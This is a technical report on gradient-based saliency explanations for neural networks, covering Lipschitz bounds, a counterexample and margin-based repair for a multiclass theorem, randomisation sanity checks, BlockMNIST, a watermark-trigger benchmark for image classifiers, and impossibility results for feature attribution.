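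Extending this to more classes looks easy, at least when the explanation determines the label exactly. The other quantity then shares at most ε bits with the label, so Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how accurately the label can be predicted from it. With 1,000 equally common classes and ε = 1, at least about 80% of those predictions must be wrong.

Wolf and colleagues also study combinations of explanations. The union of two explanations keeps everything in either, and it is valid if either one is, because one can ignore the rest. The intersection keeps only what they share. They prove in Theorem 5 that the intersection of a valid explanation and a complete one is valid, with a larger error rate.

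The proof of Theorem 5 wrongly assumes that two parts of an explanation together carry no more information about the label than the sum of what each carries alone. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it. The theorem may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

### How the properties pass between layers

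The more useful results concern the representation. A function is l-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most l times the distance between their inputs.

If a layer is consistent, so are the layers after it (Theorem 1). When two explanations are within ε of each other, the corresponding activations of a consistent layer are within β(ε) of each other. Each later layer multiplies that distance by at most its Lipschitz constant, so the activations of later layers are within β(ε) times the product of these constants.

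Theorem 2 states that if a later layer is explainable, so are the layers before it. If the activations of an early layer are within ε of each other, those of a later layer are within ε times the product of the constants of the layers in between. If the later layer is explainable, the explanations are within γ of that distance.

The weakness of both theorems is that their bounds multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. Ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2, multiply the distance by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If two explanations guarantee that activations are within 0.01 of each other at one layer, they guarantee only that the activations are within 10.24 ten layers later, a bound that may be larger than any distance between real activations.

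Such products also tend to overestimate how much a network stretches distances, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, computed such a bound for an image classifier trained without special regularisation, and it was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find in the network.

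Theorem 2 implies that if any hidden layer is explainable, similar inputs must get similar explanations, because the input counts as the earliest layer. So if tiny changes to an image completely change its explanation, no hidden layer can be explainable with a small γ unless the layers before it stretch distances enormously.

Wolf and colleagues similarly conclude from Theorem 1 that the model's output is consistent with the explanation if any layer is. This holds for the logits and the probabilities, but not in general for the predicted label, because choosing the highest logit is not a Lipschitz operation. Two inputs on either side of a class boundary can have nearly identical logits and different labels, which also undermines their multiclass theorem.

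### The multiclass theorem

Theorem 3 is the paper's "specific case study". The explanation in the theorem is the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the input, with no loss or softmax involved.

The logits are z_k = w_k · p(x), without the usual constants b_k. Between the representation f and the penultimate layer lies a function c, so p(x) = c(f(x)). The theorem assumes that:

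- c, f and the Jacobians of c and p are all Lipschitz
- no two classes have the same weights w_k
- the length |p(x)| is always at least some constant Δ > 0.

It concludes that f is second-order explainable. If two inputs have activations within ε₀ of each other and Jacobians of f within ε₁ of each other, their explanations differ by at most a constant times ε₀ + ε₁.

The proof tries to show that the two inputs have the same predicted label and then compares their gradients. The comparison is sound. Write J_f and J_c for the Jacobians of f and c, and k for the shared label. By the chain rule the explanation is w_kᵀ J_c J_f, and the difference between two explanations splits into two terms:

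w_kᵀ J_c(x₁) (J_f(x₁) − J_f(x₂)) + w_kᵀ (J_c(x₁) − J_c(x₂)) J_f(x₂)

Let l, l′ and L be the Lipschitz constants of c, of its Jacobian and of f. The length of the difference is then at most

|w_k| (l ε₁ + l′L ε₀)

The condition on the Jacobians of f is necessary. Suppose the representation is f(x) = x² and the logit equals f. The representation is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, but the gradients of the logit there are 2 and −2. This example contradicts the text before the theorem, where Wolf and colleagues say without qualification that f is "explainable".

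J_f is needed because the gradient is taken all the way back to the input. If the backward pass stops at f(x), the explanation is w_kᵀ J_c, and the bound shrinks to |w_k| l′ε₀. So for inputs with the same label, the gradient at a hidden layer depends only on that layer's activations.

### Where ReLU breaks the theorem

The assumptions exclude ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1, and this exclusion matters. Suppose the representation in the earlier one-unit network is f(x) = 1 − x, the value just before the ReLU. At x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the representations are 0.01 and −0.01, the Jacobian is −1 for both, and the predicted class is the same. But the logit gradient is 1 at the first input and 0 at the second.

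The exclusion can be narrower than the paper makes it. The proof never uses the assumption that the Jacobian of p is Lipschitz, and ε₁ already accounts for the jumps from ReLUs inside f, so the proof still holds with them. ReLUs after f can break it only if the two inputs activate different units there, since J_c is otherwise identical for both.

Another way to satisfy the theorem's assumption is to replace ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, (1/s) log(1 + exp(su)). Softplus approaches ReLU as the sharpness s grows, and its derivative has a Lipschitz constant of s/4. However, a sharp softplus makes l′ so large that the bound is almost useless.

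### The gap in the proof

The comparison of gradients works only if both inputs have the same label. To show that they do, the proof needs a gap between the predicted class's logit and every other logit. Step (12) claims that for any two classes i and j

|w_i · p(x) − w_j · p(x)| ≥ |w_i − w_j| Δ

The left side is the absolute value of (w_i − w_j) · p(x). The product of the lengths, |w_i − w_j| |p(x)|, is an upper bound on that value, but the proof uses it as a lower bound. If p(x) is orthogonal to w_i − w_j, the two logits are equal, however long p(x) is and however different the weights are.

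A counterexample needs only two dimensions. Let p(x) = f(x) = x, let the class weights be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let the two inputs be (1, δ) and (1, −δ) for a small positive δ. Every assumption of the theorem holds, with Δ = 1. The logits are 1 + δ and 1 − δ for the first input, and the same values in reverse order for the second. They differ by only 2δ, which contradicts the lower bound of 2 in step (12).

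The representations are 2δ apart, and the Jacobians are identical. The first input belongs to class 1 and its explanation is (1, 1), while the second belongs to class 2 and its explanation is (1, −1). The explanations stay exactly 2 apart as δ shrinks, although according to the theorem they should come together.

Wolf and colleagues assume a discrete set of inputs to simplify their arguments about information. If the set is also finite, δ can't become arbitrarily small, and the theorem's conclusion holds with a large enough constant. For example, if the smallest value of δ is 0.001, a constant of 1,000 is enough. But the conclusion is then almost trivial, because some constant would also work if each input were assigned a random picture as its explanation, as long as no two inputs had identical activations.

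There appears to be no published correction or extension of the theorem.

### Repairing the theorem with a margin

The missing assumption is a margin, a gap between the highest logit and the second highest. Suppose the network predicts class i for x₁. If the activations at f move by at most ε₀, p moves by at most lε₀, and the gap between the logits of i and j changes by at most |w_i − w_j| lε₀. So the label of x₂ is also i if, for every other class j,

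z_i(x₁) − z_j(x₁) > |w_i − w_j| lε₀

If this condition replaces step (12), the rest of the proof holds, and the explanations differ by at most |w_i| (l ε₁ + l′L ε₀).

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the same condition for changes to the input, to guarantee that no small disturbance can fool a classifier. So this condition was already available in the literature on robustness. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of that literature, gives a closely related margin condition.

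The network with fur and ears illustrates the condition. If f is the hidden layer, c does nothing and l = 1. At the activations (1, 0.5), the cat logit leads the dog logit by 1, and the weights of the two classes differ by (0, 2), a vector of length 2, so the allowed distance is 0.5. The lead over "car" is 4.5 and allows a larger distance, 1.09. The condition therefore guarantees the label "cat" for all activations less than 0.5 away. This guarantee can't be improved here, because cat and dog tie at (1, 0), which is exactly 0.5 away.

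If every input in the set has a margin of at least μ, the conclusion extends to pairs of inputs at any distance. Because p is Lipschitz, explanations have a maximum length, so two of them can differ by at most a fixed amount. When the activations are too far apart for the margin to guarantee a shared label, that amount is at most a constant times ε₀. The constant is proportional to 1/μ, so the bound is weaker when μ is small.

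The assumption of a minimum margin can't hold for all possible images. If one image fades gradually into another with a different label, the top two logits must tie somewhere along the way. The assumption can hold for a finite dataset, where one can measure the smallest margin, or for a set of inputs that leaves out a strip around each boundary. Ambiguous examples, such as the photographs of birds that resemble two species, are the most likely to violate it, and an explanation of the choice is often most useful for these examples.

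Comparing only inputs with the same predicted label avoids the margin. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) do this in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. Their measure, relative representation stability, divides the relative change in an explanation by the relative change in the hidden activations, for small changes to the input that leave the predicted label the same. They also show that the instability with respect to the input is at most a Lipschitz constant times the instability with respect to the hidden layer, much as in Theorem 2. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) includes the measure in its review of the field. The measure describes what one observes in a given network and doesn't replace the theorem.

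### A version for the loss gradient

The result for the gradient of the loss, promised in the paper's introduction, can be derived with the same tools. The derivation below is original to this report.

Fix a label y and use it for every input. Write u(x) for the loss gradient at the penultimate layer, which, as before, is

u(x) = Σ_j (π_j − y_j) w_j

The loss gradient at the input is uᵀ J_c J_f. It has the same form as the logit gradient, except that u(x) replaces the fixed weights w_k.

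Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the matrix of class weights can stretch a vector. The vector of differences π_j − y_j has length at most √2, so u has length at most √2 ‖W‖.

The bound also depends on how fast u can change. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the probabilities move at most half as far as the logits. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, so this result halves this part of the bound. When the activations at f are within ε₀, the logits are within ‖W‖ lε₀, the probabilities are within half of that, and u changes by at most ½‖W‖² lε₀.

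Splitting the difference between two loss gradients into three terms, one each for the changes in u, J_c and J_f, gives

|∇L_y(x₁) − ∇L_y(x₂)| ≤ (½‖W‖² l²L + √2 ‖W‖ l′L) ε₀ + √2 ‖W‖ l ε₁

So f is second-order explainable by the loss gradient for a fixed label. The result does not require a margin, a minimum length for p(x) or distinct weights. The gradient does not jump at a class boundary, because the label stays the same and softmax is smooth. The restriction on ReLUs after f still applies.

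Explanations of predictions normally use the predicted label, so the jump returns at the boundary between classes i and j, where that label switches. Since L_i − L_j = z_j − z_i, the loss gradient jumps there by the difference between the two logit gradients, as does the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Requiring a margin, or comparing only inputs with the same label, removes the problem for both gradients.

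The counterexample shows all three cases. The table gives the distance between the explanations of (1, δ) and (1, −δ):

| δ | Distance between representations | Logit gradient, predicted class | Loss gradient, predicted class | Loss gradient, class 1 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.199 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.020 |

With a fixed label, the distance between the explanations shrinks as the representations get closer. Here ‖W‖ = √2, l and L are 1, and l′ and ε₁ are 0, so the bound is 2δ. The true distance is 2 tanh(δ), which is almost the same for small δ. The bound will be much looser for a deep network, since l and L are products over layers.

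This is a reason to use the same label throughout when comparing explanations across a class boundary. The map then shows something slightly different, such as what makes each image more or less cat-like, including images that the network classifies as dogs.

### Why the explanation doesn't determine the representation

Even when repaired, Theorem 3 only supports inferences from the representation to the explanation. It does not imply consistency, which fails for logit gradients in ordinary cases.

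The Jacobian of a ReLU network depends only on which units are active. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) calls a set of inputs with the same active units a linear region. Within a region, the logit gradient of each class is constant, even though the activations generally vary with the input.

In the network with fur and ears, doubling the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) leaves both units active and the prediction at "cat". The cat logit gradient is (2, 3, −0.5) before and after, but the hidden activations go from (1, 0.5) to (2, 1). Multiplying the input by 100 gives activations of (100, 50) with the same gradient. If the inputs have no upper limit, no finite β can satisfy the definition of consistency, even for identical explanations. If they do have a limit, as pixels do, β(ε) is finite but doesn't approach zero as ε does.

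Smooth activation functions don't guarantee recovery either, since it fails even for a linear classifier, which is as smooth as a function can be.

The loss gradient does better, since in the toy network it determines both hidden activations. But consistency also requires nearly equal explanations to come from nearby activations, and saturation prevents this. When the same input is multiplied by 10 and by 20, the loss gradients for "cat" at the input differ by about 0.0001, while the activations are 11.2 apart. Larger multiples bring the gradients still closer together and push the activations further apart.

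### What many gradients can recover

Gradients at many inputs can give a lot of information about a network's hidden layer, even though a single gradient gives little. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) use the fact that gradients are constant within a region. They search along a line for two points that are close together but have different gradients. Usually a single hidden unit switches on or off between such points, so the gradients differ by that unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight, up to sign.

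In the toy network, for example, the gradient of the cat logit is (2, 3, −0.5) when both units are active and (2, 2, 0) when the ears unit is off. The difference, (0, 1, −0.5), equals the ears unit's input weights in h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₃), because that unit has a weight of 1 in the cat logit.

Repeating the search finds every unit, and solving a set of linear equations then determines the signs. For a network with one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to h log h is enough, with high probability, to reconstruct a network that computes the same function. The number doesn't depend on how many features the input has. They were concerned that a company offering gradient explanations of a private model may be revealing the model itself.

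The proof shows that the hidden units can be recovered, up to their order and scale, if the network has a single output and one hidden layer without constants, the units' weights are linearly independent, and the person querying the network can choose the inputs. For other networks, Milli and colleagues fitted a new model to the observed gradients. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, this needed far fewer queries than fitting a model to predictions. A model trained to match the original's gradients reproduces its behaviour but doesn't necessarily have the same hidden layers.

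Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much the representations of networks with the same behaviour can differ. They study networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x and have hidden activations W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the input gradients are unchanged too. But the replacement can stretch or rotate the hidden activations, and can change which inputs have similar activations.

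An analysis of all optimal solutions shows that the hidden layer can take almost any form. In one demonstration, a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, and its hidden activations for those items trace the outline of an elephant. The network solves the task perfectly, but the similarities between its activations reveal nothing about the hierarchy.

A linear network is the worst case for recovery because it has no boundaries between regions for a search like the one by Milli and colleagues to find. Braun and colleagues report the same dissociation in simulations of nonlinear networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, also warns that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations.

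This failure differs from inconsistency. Consistency concerns two inputs to one network, with f fixed, whereas Braun and colleagues compare networks with different versions of f. In practice, someone with access to the weights can compute f(x) directly and does not need to recover it, but someone with only the gradients at the input, even at every possible input, may not be able to tell which of many possible hidden layers produced them.

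Extra conditions can narrow the range of possible representations. Among the solutions that Braun and colleagues study, those with the smallest total weight norm all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and their activations differ only by rotations and reflections. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights also have to use representations that reflect the task. A network can generalise well and tolerate noise in its input without such representations.

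## Testing an explanation against the trained network

A proof covers a whole family of networks, but its constants are often too large to be useful for any one of them. For a particular network, it is more informative to change the weights or the input and check whether the map responds as it should. Such experiments also reveal failures that the formal definition of dependence allows, such as a blank map that stays blank when someone replaces the trained network with an untrained one.

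### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests because explanations are hard to assess and judging them by eye can mislead. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network or training data, yet its output looks much like several kinds of saliency map.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and moving block by block toward the input until no learned weights remain. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

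For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them. The network memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network that learned the correct labels.

The comparison used the rank correlation of the maps' pixels, with and without absolute values. On ImageNet it also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the correlation between the maps' histograms of edge directions. The gradients were those of the logits.

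| Method | After randomising weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers plausible parts of the object |

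Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed as well.

The measures give conflicting results for integrated gradients. If the signs are kept, the rank correlation with the original map falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. If absolute values are used, the correlation stays high, and a person can still make out the photographed bird in the map. This is because methods of this kind multiply the gradient by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, most pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image still dominated the result.

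Even a plain gradient can trace outlines in an untrained network. In a network with one convolutional layer of 3 by 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. All pixels in a uniform region get the same value, while an edge changes which units are active, so it shows up in the gradient map. This happens with a random filter too, so a recognisable outline is no evidence that the map reflects training.

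### Why guided backpropagation can ignore later layers

With guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at every ReLU, the map is a sum over the active units of the first hidden layer:

map = Σ_j r_j v_j

Here v_j is the list of input weights of unit j, and r_j is the value that reaches that unit in the backward pass. In an ordinary gradient, r_j can be positive or negative, depending on the later layers. In guided backpropagation it is never negative, so the later layers can change the size of each v_j's contribution to the mixture but not its sign.

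In the network with fur and ears, both units are active on the example input, so every guided map has the form a(1, 1, 0) + b(0, 1, −0.5), where a and b are at least zero. These two directions are 51 degrees apart, so any two guided maps for this input that aren't blank are at most 51 degrees apart. This limit holds even when the class weights are randomised, whereas ordinary gradients can point in opposite directions.

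With many units, the mixture tends to resemble the image. Suppose the input weights are random, with all directions equally likely, and there are no added constants. A unit is active when v_j · x is positive, so the weight vector of every active unit has a positive component along x. If the units' coefficients are positive and unrelated to the directions of their weight vectors, the components at right angles to x largely cancel and the sum points roughly along x. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that guided backpropagation partially recovers the input and, under certain conditions, does not respond to random weights.

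A related effect occurs in methods whose backward pass multiplies only by matrices with positive entries, such as some versions of relevance propagation. Each multiplication brings different starting vectors closer in direction. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart, into vectors 37 degrees apart. A second multiplication reduces the angle to 13 degrees and a third to 4. After enough layers, the map has almost the same direction whichever class it is meant to explain. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), among others, for the finding that several methods with modified backward passes fail basic checks.

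### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a single digit. If an untrained network already responds to the digit, a correct map for the trained network will look much like the map for the untrained one. ImageNet photographs, with one object near the centre, may cause the same problem.

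They therefore designed tasks for which trained and untrained networks should give different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso after training, but highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained.

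These comparisons are visual and address only part of the criticism. Guided backpropagation clearly depends on some of the weights. But training can change both the early and later layers, and by the formula above, changes in the early layers alone can change the map. A test of whether the map ignores the later layers therefore has to keep the early layers fixed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurements. SSIM includes the factor

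(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Independent noise has zero covariance, so this factor is close to zero, which the test counts as a large and therefore good change. With variances of 0.04 and C = 0.0009, two unrelated noise patches get 0.01, while two patches with a correlation of one half get 0.51. A noisy method can thus outscore one that correctly preserves part of the map. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, so their good score may partly reflect noise.

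The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant and the outline of a fish stayed relevant. In ResNet-34, skip connections copy activations past each block, so the 1,000 logits still correlated with their original values after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer. A faithful map should therefore also stay similar to the original.

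Binder and his co-authors also found that when they blurred the image patch by patch in order of importance, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient. Binder and several of the others helped develop relevance propagation, so they have a stake in this result, though that doesn't affect the algebra.

Neither objection fully answers the evidence against guided backpropagation. The noise argument is a reason to discount a good score, but guided backpropagation failed because its map did not change. The preservation argument applies only while some trained layers remain, yet Adebayo and colleagues report no change at any stage, including the last, where every weight is random. Guided backpropagation's success with blurring might come from highlighting edges, which tend to lie on objects and which blurring destroys. Running an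 edge detector through the same test would show how much of that success edges explain.

Both groups of critics accept that an explanation must depend on the model. Binder and colleagues also mention later work in which integrated gradients passed the test once the researchers kept the signs of the attributions, which agrees with the signed correlations in the original study. So the test works best for rejecting methods, not ranking them. It helps to record how much both the logits and the map changed, because a stable map is a fault only if the function has changed.

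### The extra change in a loss gradient

Randomising the top layer changes both the logit gradients and the probabilities that weight them in the loss gradient. A loss map can therefore change a great deal even if every logit gradient stays the same.

Suppose we add 4 to the "car" logit in the toy network and change nothing else. The network still predicts "cat", now with a probability of 51%, but the probability of "car" rises from under 1% to 31%. The logit gradients don't change, but the negative loss gradient for "cat" at the hidden layer changes from (0.03, 0.54) to (1.23, 0.68), so fur overtakes ears as the most important feature.

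This response is correct because fur rules out "car", but it does not show whether the map depends on the hidden layers. To test that, one can keep the original coefficients at the logits, here (−0.275, 0.267, 0.008), and backpropagate them through the randomised network. Any change in the map then comes from the layers rather than the new probabilities.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight pixels that the prediction doesn't rely on. The obvious way to test this is to remove the highlighted pixels, as Wang and Wang did with their bird images. But an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike the training images, so the network may fail for that reason alone.

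Shah and colleagues avoid this by training a new network on the altered images. They rank the pixels of every image by the absolute value of the gradient and make two datasets, one that keeps only the top k% of pixels and one that keeps only the bottom k%. They then train a new network on each and subtract:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means pixels with small gradients carry more information about the label than pixels with large gradients.

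The score was positive for a small fully connected network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On Fashion MNIST, it was no better than random for most values of k. It was negative for standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%.

The main experiments use the gradient of the predicted class's logit. An appendix repeats the two ResNet experiments with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and the score is again negative when k is below 30%, so using the loss instead doesn't solve the problem. The architecture makes some difference. At k = 20% on CIFAR-10, the score was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG-11.

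DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features. The positions of the remaining pixels can also reveal the label. If the pixels with large gradients form the shape of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise. Filling the gaps with noise instead of zeros gave the same results on CIFAR-10, but noise doesn't remove the hole's shape. Testing without retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because the results then varied between architectures and datasets.

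### BlockMNIST

To avoid these doubts, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern in every image and carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

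The trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and almost no prediction changed when the researchers blacked out the uninformative block. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained networks on images that always had the digit at the top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit. They also ruled out leftover noise from the initial weights as the cause, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

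Five other methods also marked the uninformative block: integrated gradients, relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and occlusion.

A theorem in the paper describes an idealised case, this time using the loss gradient. The input has d blocks, and the signal appears in a randomly chosen block among the first d/2, never in the rest. For a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin solution whose loss gradient has the same length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the others. The logit gradient would lead to the same conclusion, because the network has a single output and the two gradients lie on the same line.

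Suppose an input has ten features, and its label, 1 or −1, appears in one of the first five while the other nine are zero. A linear classifier that adds up the first five features classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of those five and 0 for the others. The gradient shows which features can matter, but not which one matters for a given input. In an experiment with a hidden layer of 10,000 units, ordinary training gave the same pattern.

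The leaked gradient is calculated correctly. Drawing a faint stroke in the uninformative block would change the output, because the network has learned to detect digits there. The map therefore reflects what the network learned across the dataset, and a reader who takes it as a list of the pixels behind this prediction will be wrong about half the image. For networks that Shah and colleagues trained to withstand adversarial changes, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit.

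### A planted trigger

BlockMNIST images are artificial, but Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) put a known cause of the network's predictions into ordinary photographs in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They add a faint watermark, the trigger, to some training images and change their labels to a target class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns images with the trigger to the target class, in some cases every time.

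The test uses an explanation of the target class to rank the pixels of an image with the trigger, then replaces the top-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels of the clean image. If the top-ranked pixels cover the trigger, the network should stop predicting the target class and return to the true one. Yang and colleagues also record what share of the trigger's pixels are among the top-ranked ones. Because the replacement pixels come from the clean image, the altered image stays close to the training data and the network doesn't need retraining.

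In tests of nine methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of traffic signs and ImageNet, methods based on pixel gradients generally beat Grad-CAM, whose maps are too coarse to outline the trigger. Plain gradients did better with absolute values, whereas Shah and colleagues found that a signed ranking helped standard ResNets when k was below 50%.

The choice between logits and probabilities had mixed effects:

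- Grad-CAM and similar methods removed the trigger's effect better with probabilities.
- Path-integral methods, as mentioned earlier, did better with logits.
- Plain gradients varied between datasets on this measure, but they located the trigger's pixels better with logits, as did path-integral methods.
- The difference between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew.

Yang and colleagues attribute the shrinking difference to softmax, which spreads the probability over more classes. The shrinking difference is also consistent with Eriksson and colleagues' suggestion that the gradients of many unlikely classes cancel.

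Logits locate the trigger better, but that doesn't necessarily make them the better explanation. In a poisoned photograph of a horse, the strongest rival to the target class is probably "horse". The probability gradient subtracts the logit gradient of that rival, so it marks the horse as evidence against the target. If pixels are ranked by absolute value, the horse then competes with the trigger for the top ranks. The network may well be sensitive to both, but the benchmark counts only the trigger as correct. For plain gradients, the weighted contrast must rank the pixels exactly as the probability does, and Yang and colleagues did find that a contrastive output performed worse than their preferred setup for these methods.

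Gradients do well here and badly on BlockMNIST. One likely reason is that the watermark seems to occupy the same pixels in every poisoned image, as the digit does in the version of BlockMNIST without leakage. A trigger is also an unusually strong and simple cue, so a method that finds one may still miss the weaker and more variable features behind an ordinary prediction. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to find.

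### What complete attributions can't guarantee

In all these experiments a better method might have done better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for one large group of methods there is a limit that no refinement can remove. It applies to every method with two properties:

- It is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
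- It is linear, so if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution of one feature and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near x, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. By the theorem, whatever rule the user follows, the worst-case probability of a correct decision when the output rises and the worst-case probability when it falls add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

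The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around x and that the baseline sometimes falls outside the region of interest. It also assumes that the class of models can combine any of the behaviours in question near x with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

The idea of the proof is clear with one feature, a baseline of 0 and x = 1. Completeness forces the attribution to be s(1) − s(0). Compare two models:

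- The output equals x, so it rises through 1 at x = 1.
- The output climbs from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with slope −1, so it falls through 1 at x = 1.

Both attributions are 1, so a user can't tell from them whether to raise or lower the feature. The general proof adjusts the model far from x until the attribution takes any desired value, without changing the model near x.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. In the example they are 1 and −1, which answers the question. The same holds for loss gradients. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient times input, because its shares need not add up to the output in networks with bias terms.

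Bilodeau and colleagues add a proposition that the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. As printed, it uses one neighbourhood size for the whole class of models, which can't be right for a class as rich as theirs. Whatever the size, some model is flat at x but has a bump inside the neighbourhood, so its gradient at x is zero, just like a constant model's. The claim holds for one network at a time, or for a class in which the slopes can't change too quickly. For larger changes, a plain gradient can also mislead, as it did for the one-unit network at x = 2.

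The theorem is about the worst case, and training might not produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

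The image result looks worse than the trigger benchmark result, partly because the task is harder. Changing a single pixel hardly affects an image classifier's output, while a watermark changes many pixels together. Even so, the result is a good reason not to read a single bright pixel in an explanation as a prediction of what changing that pixel would do.

They recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and we want to detect output changes of more than 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials find such a change at least 92% of the time for one feature. For ten features moving together, the test needs about 20,000 trials to be right more than 90% of the time. A gradient is therefore still useful for choosing which few features to test.

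*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to lead to similar attributions. If so, agreement between two methods that satisfy them is weak evidence that either is right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers models that perform equally well but rely on different correlated features. If two features always have the same value, a network may use the first and, after retraining, the second. A faithful ranking must then change too. This limits what a ranking can reveal about the task, but a gradient can still be faithful to the network it was computed from.

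### A checklist

The experiments in this section used convolutional networks and small fully connected ones, so their results are only a starting point for judging newer architectures. Grad-CAM produced nonsensical maps on a vision transformer, and attribution patching made large errors in some language models, so there is reason to repeat the checks on the network being explained. For a single prediction, the test in the last row is the most direct.

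| Test | Sense | What a pass supports | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Dependence | The map depends on the weights somehow, though noise would pass too | The untrained network gives a similar map |
| Randomise only the later layers, with the coefficients at the logits fixed | Dependence | The later layers affect the map | The map stays the same although the logits change |
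| Shuffle the labels and retrain | Dependence | The map depends on what the network learned from the labels | Both networks give similar maps |
| Compare maps for inputs with nearly equal activations and the same label | Dependence | The map is stable where the representation is | Nearly equal activations, very different maps |
| Compare activations for inputs with nearly equal maps | Recovery | The map narrows down the activations, for these inputs | Nearly equal maps, distant activations |
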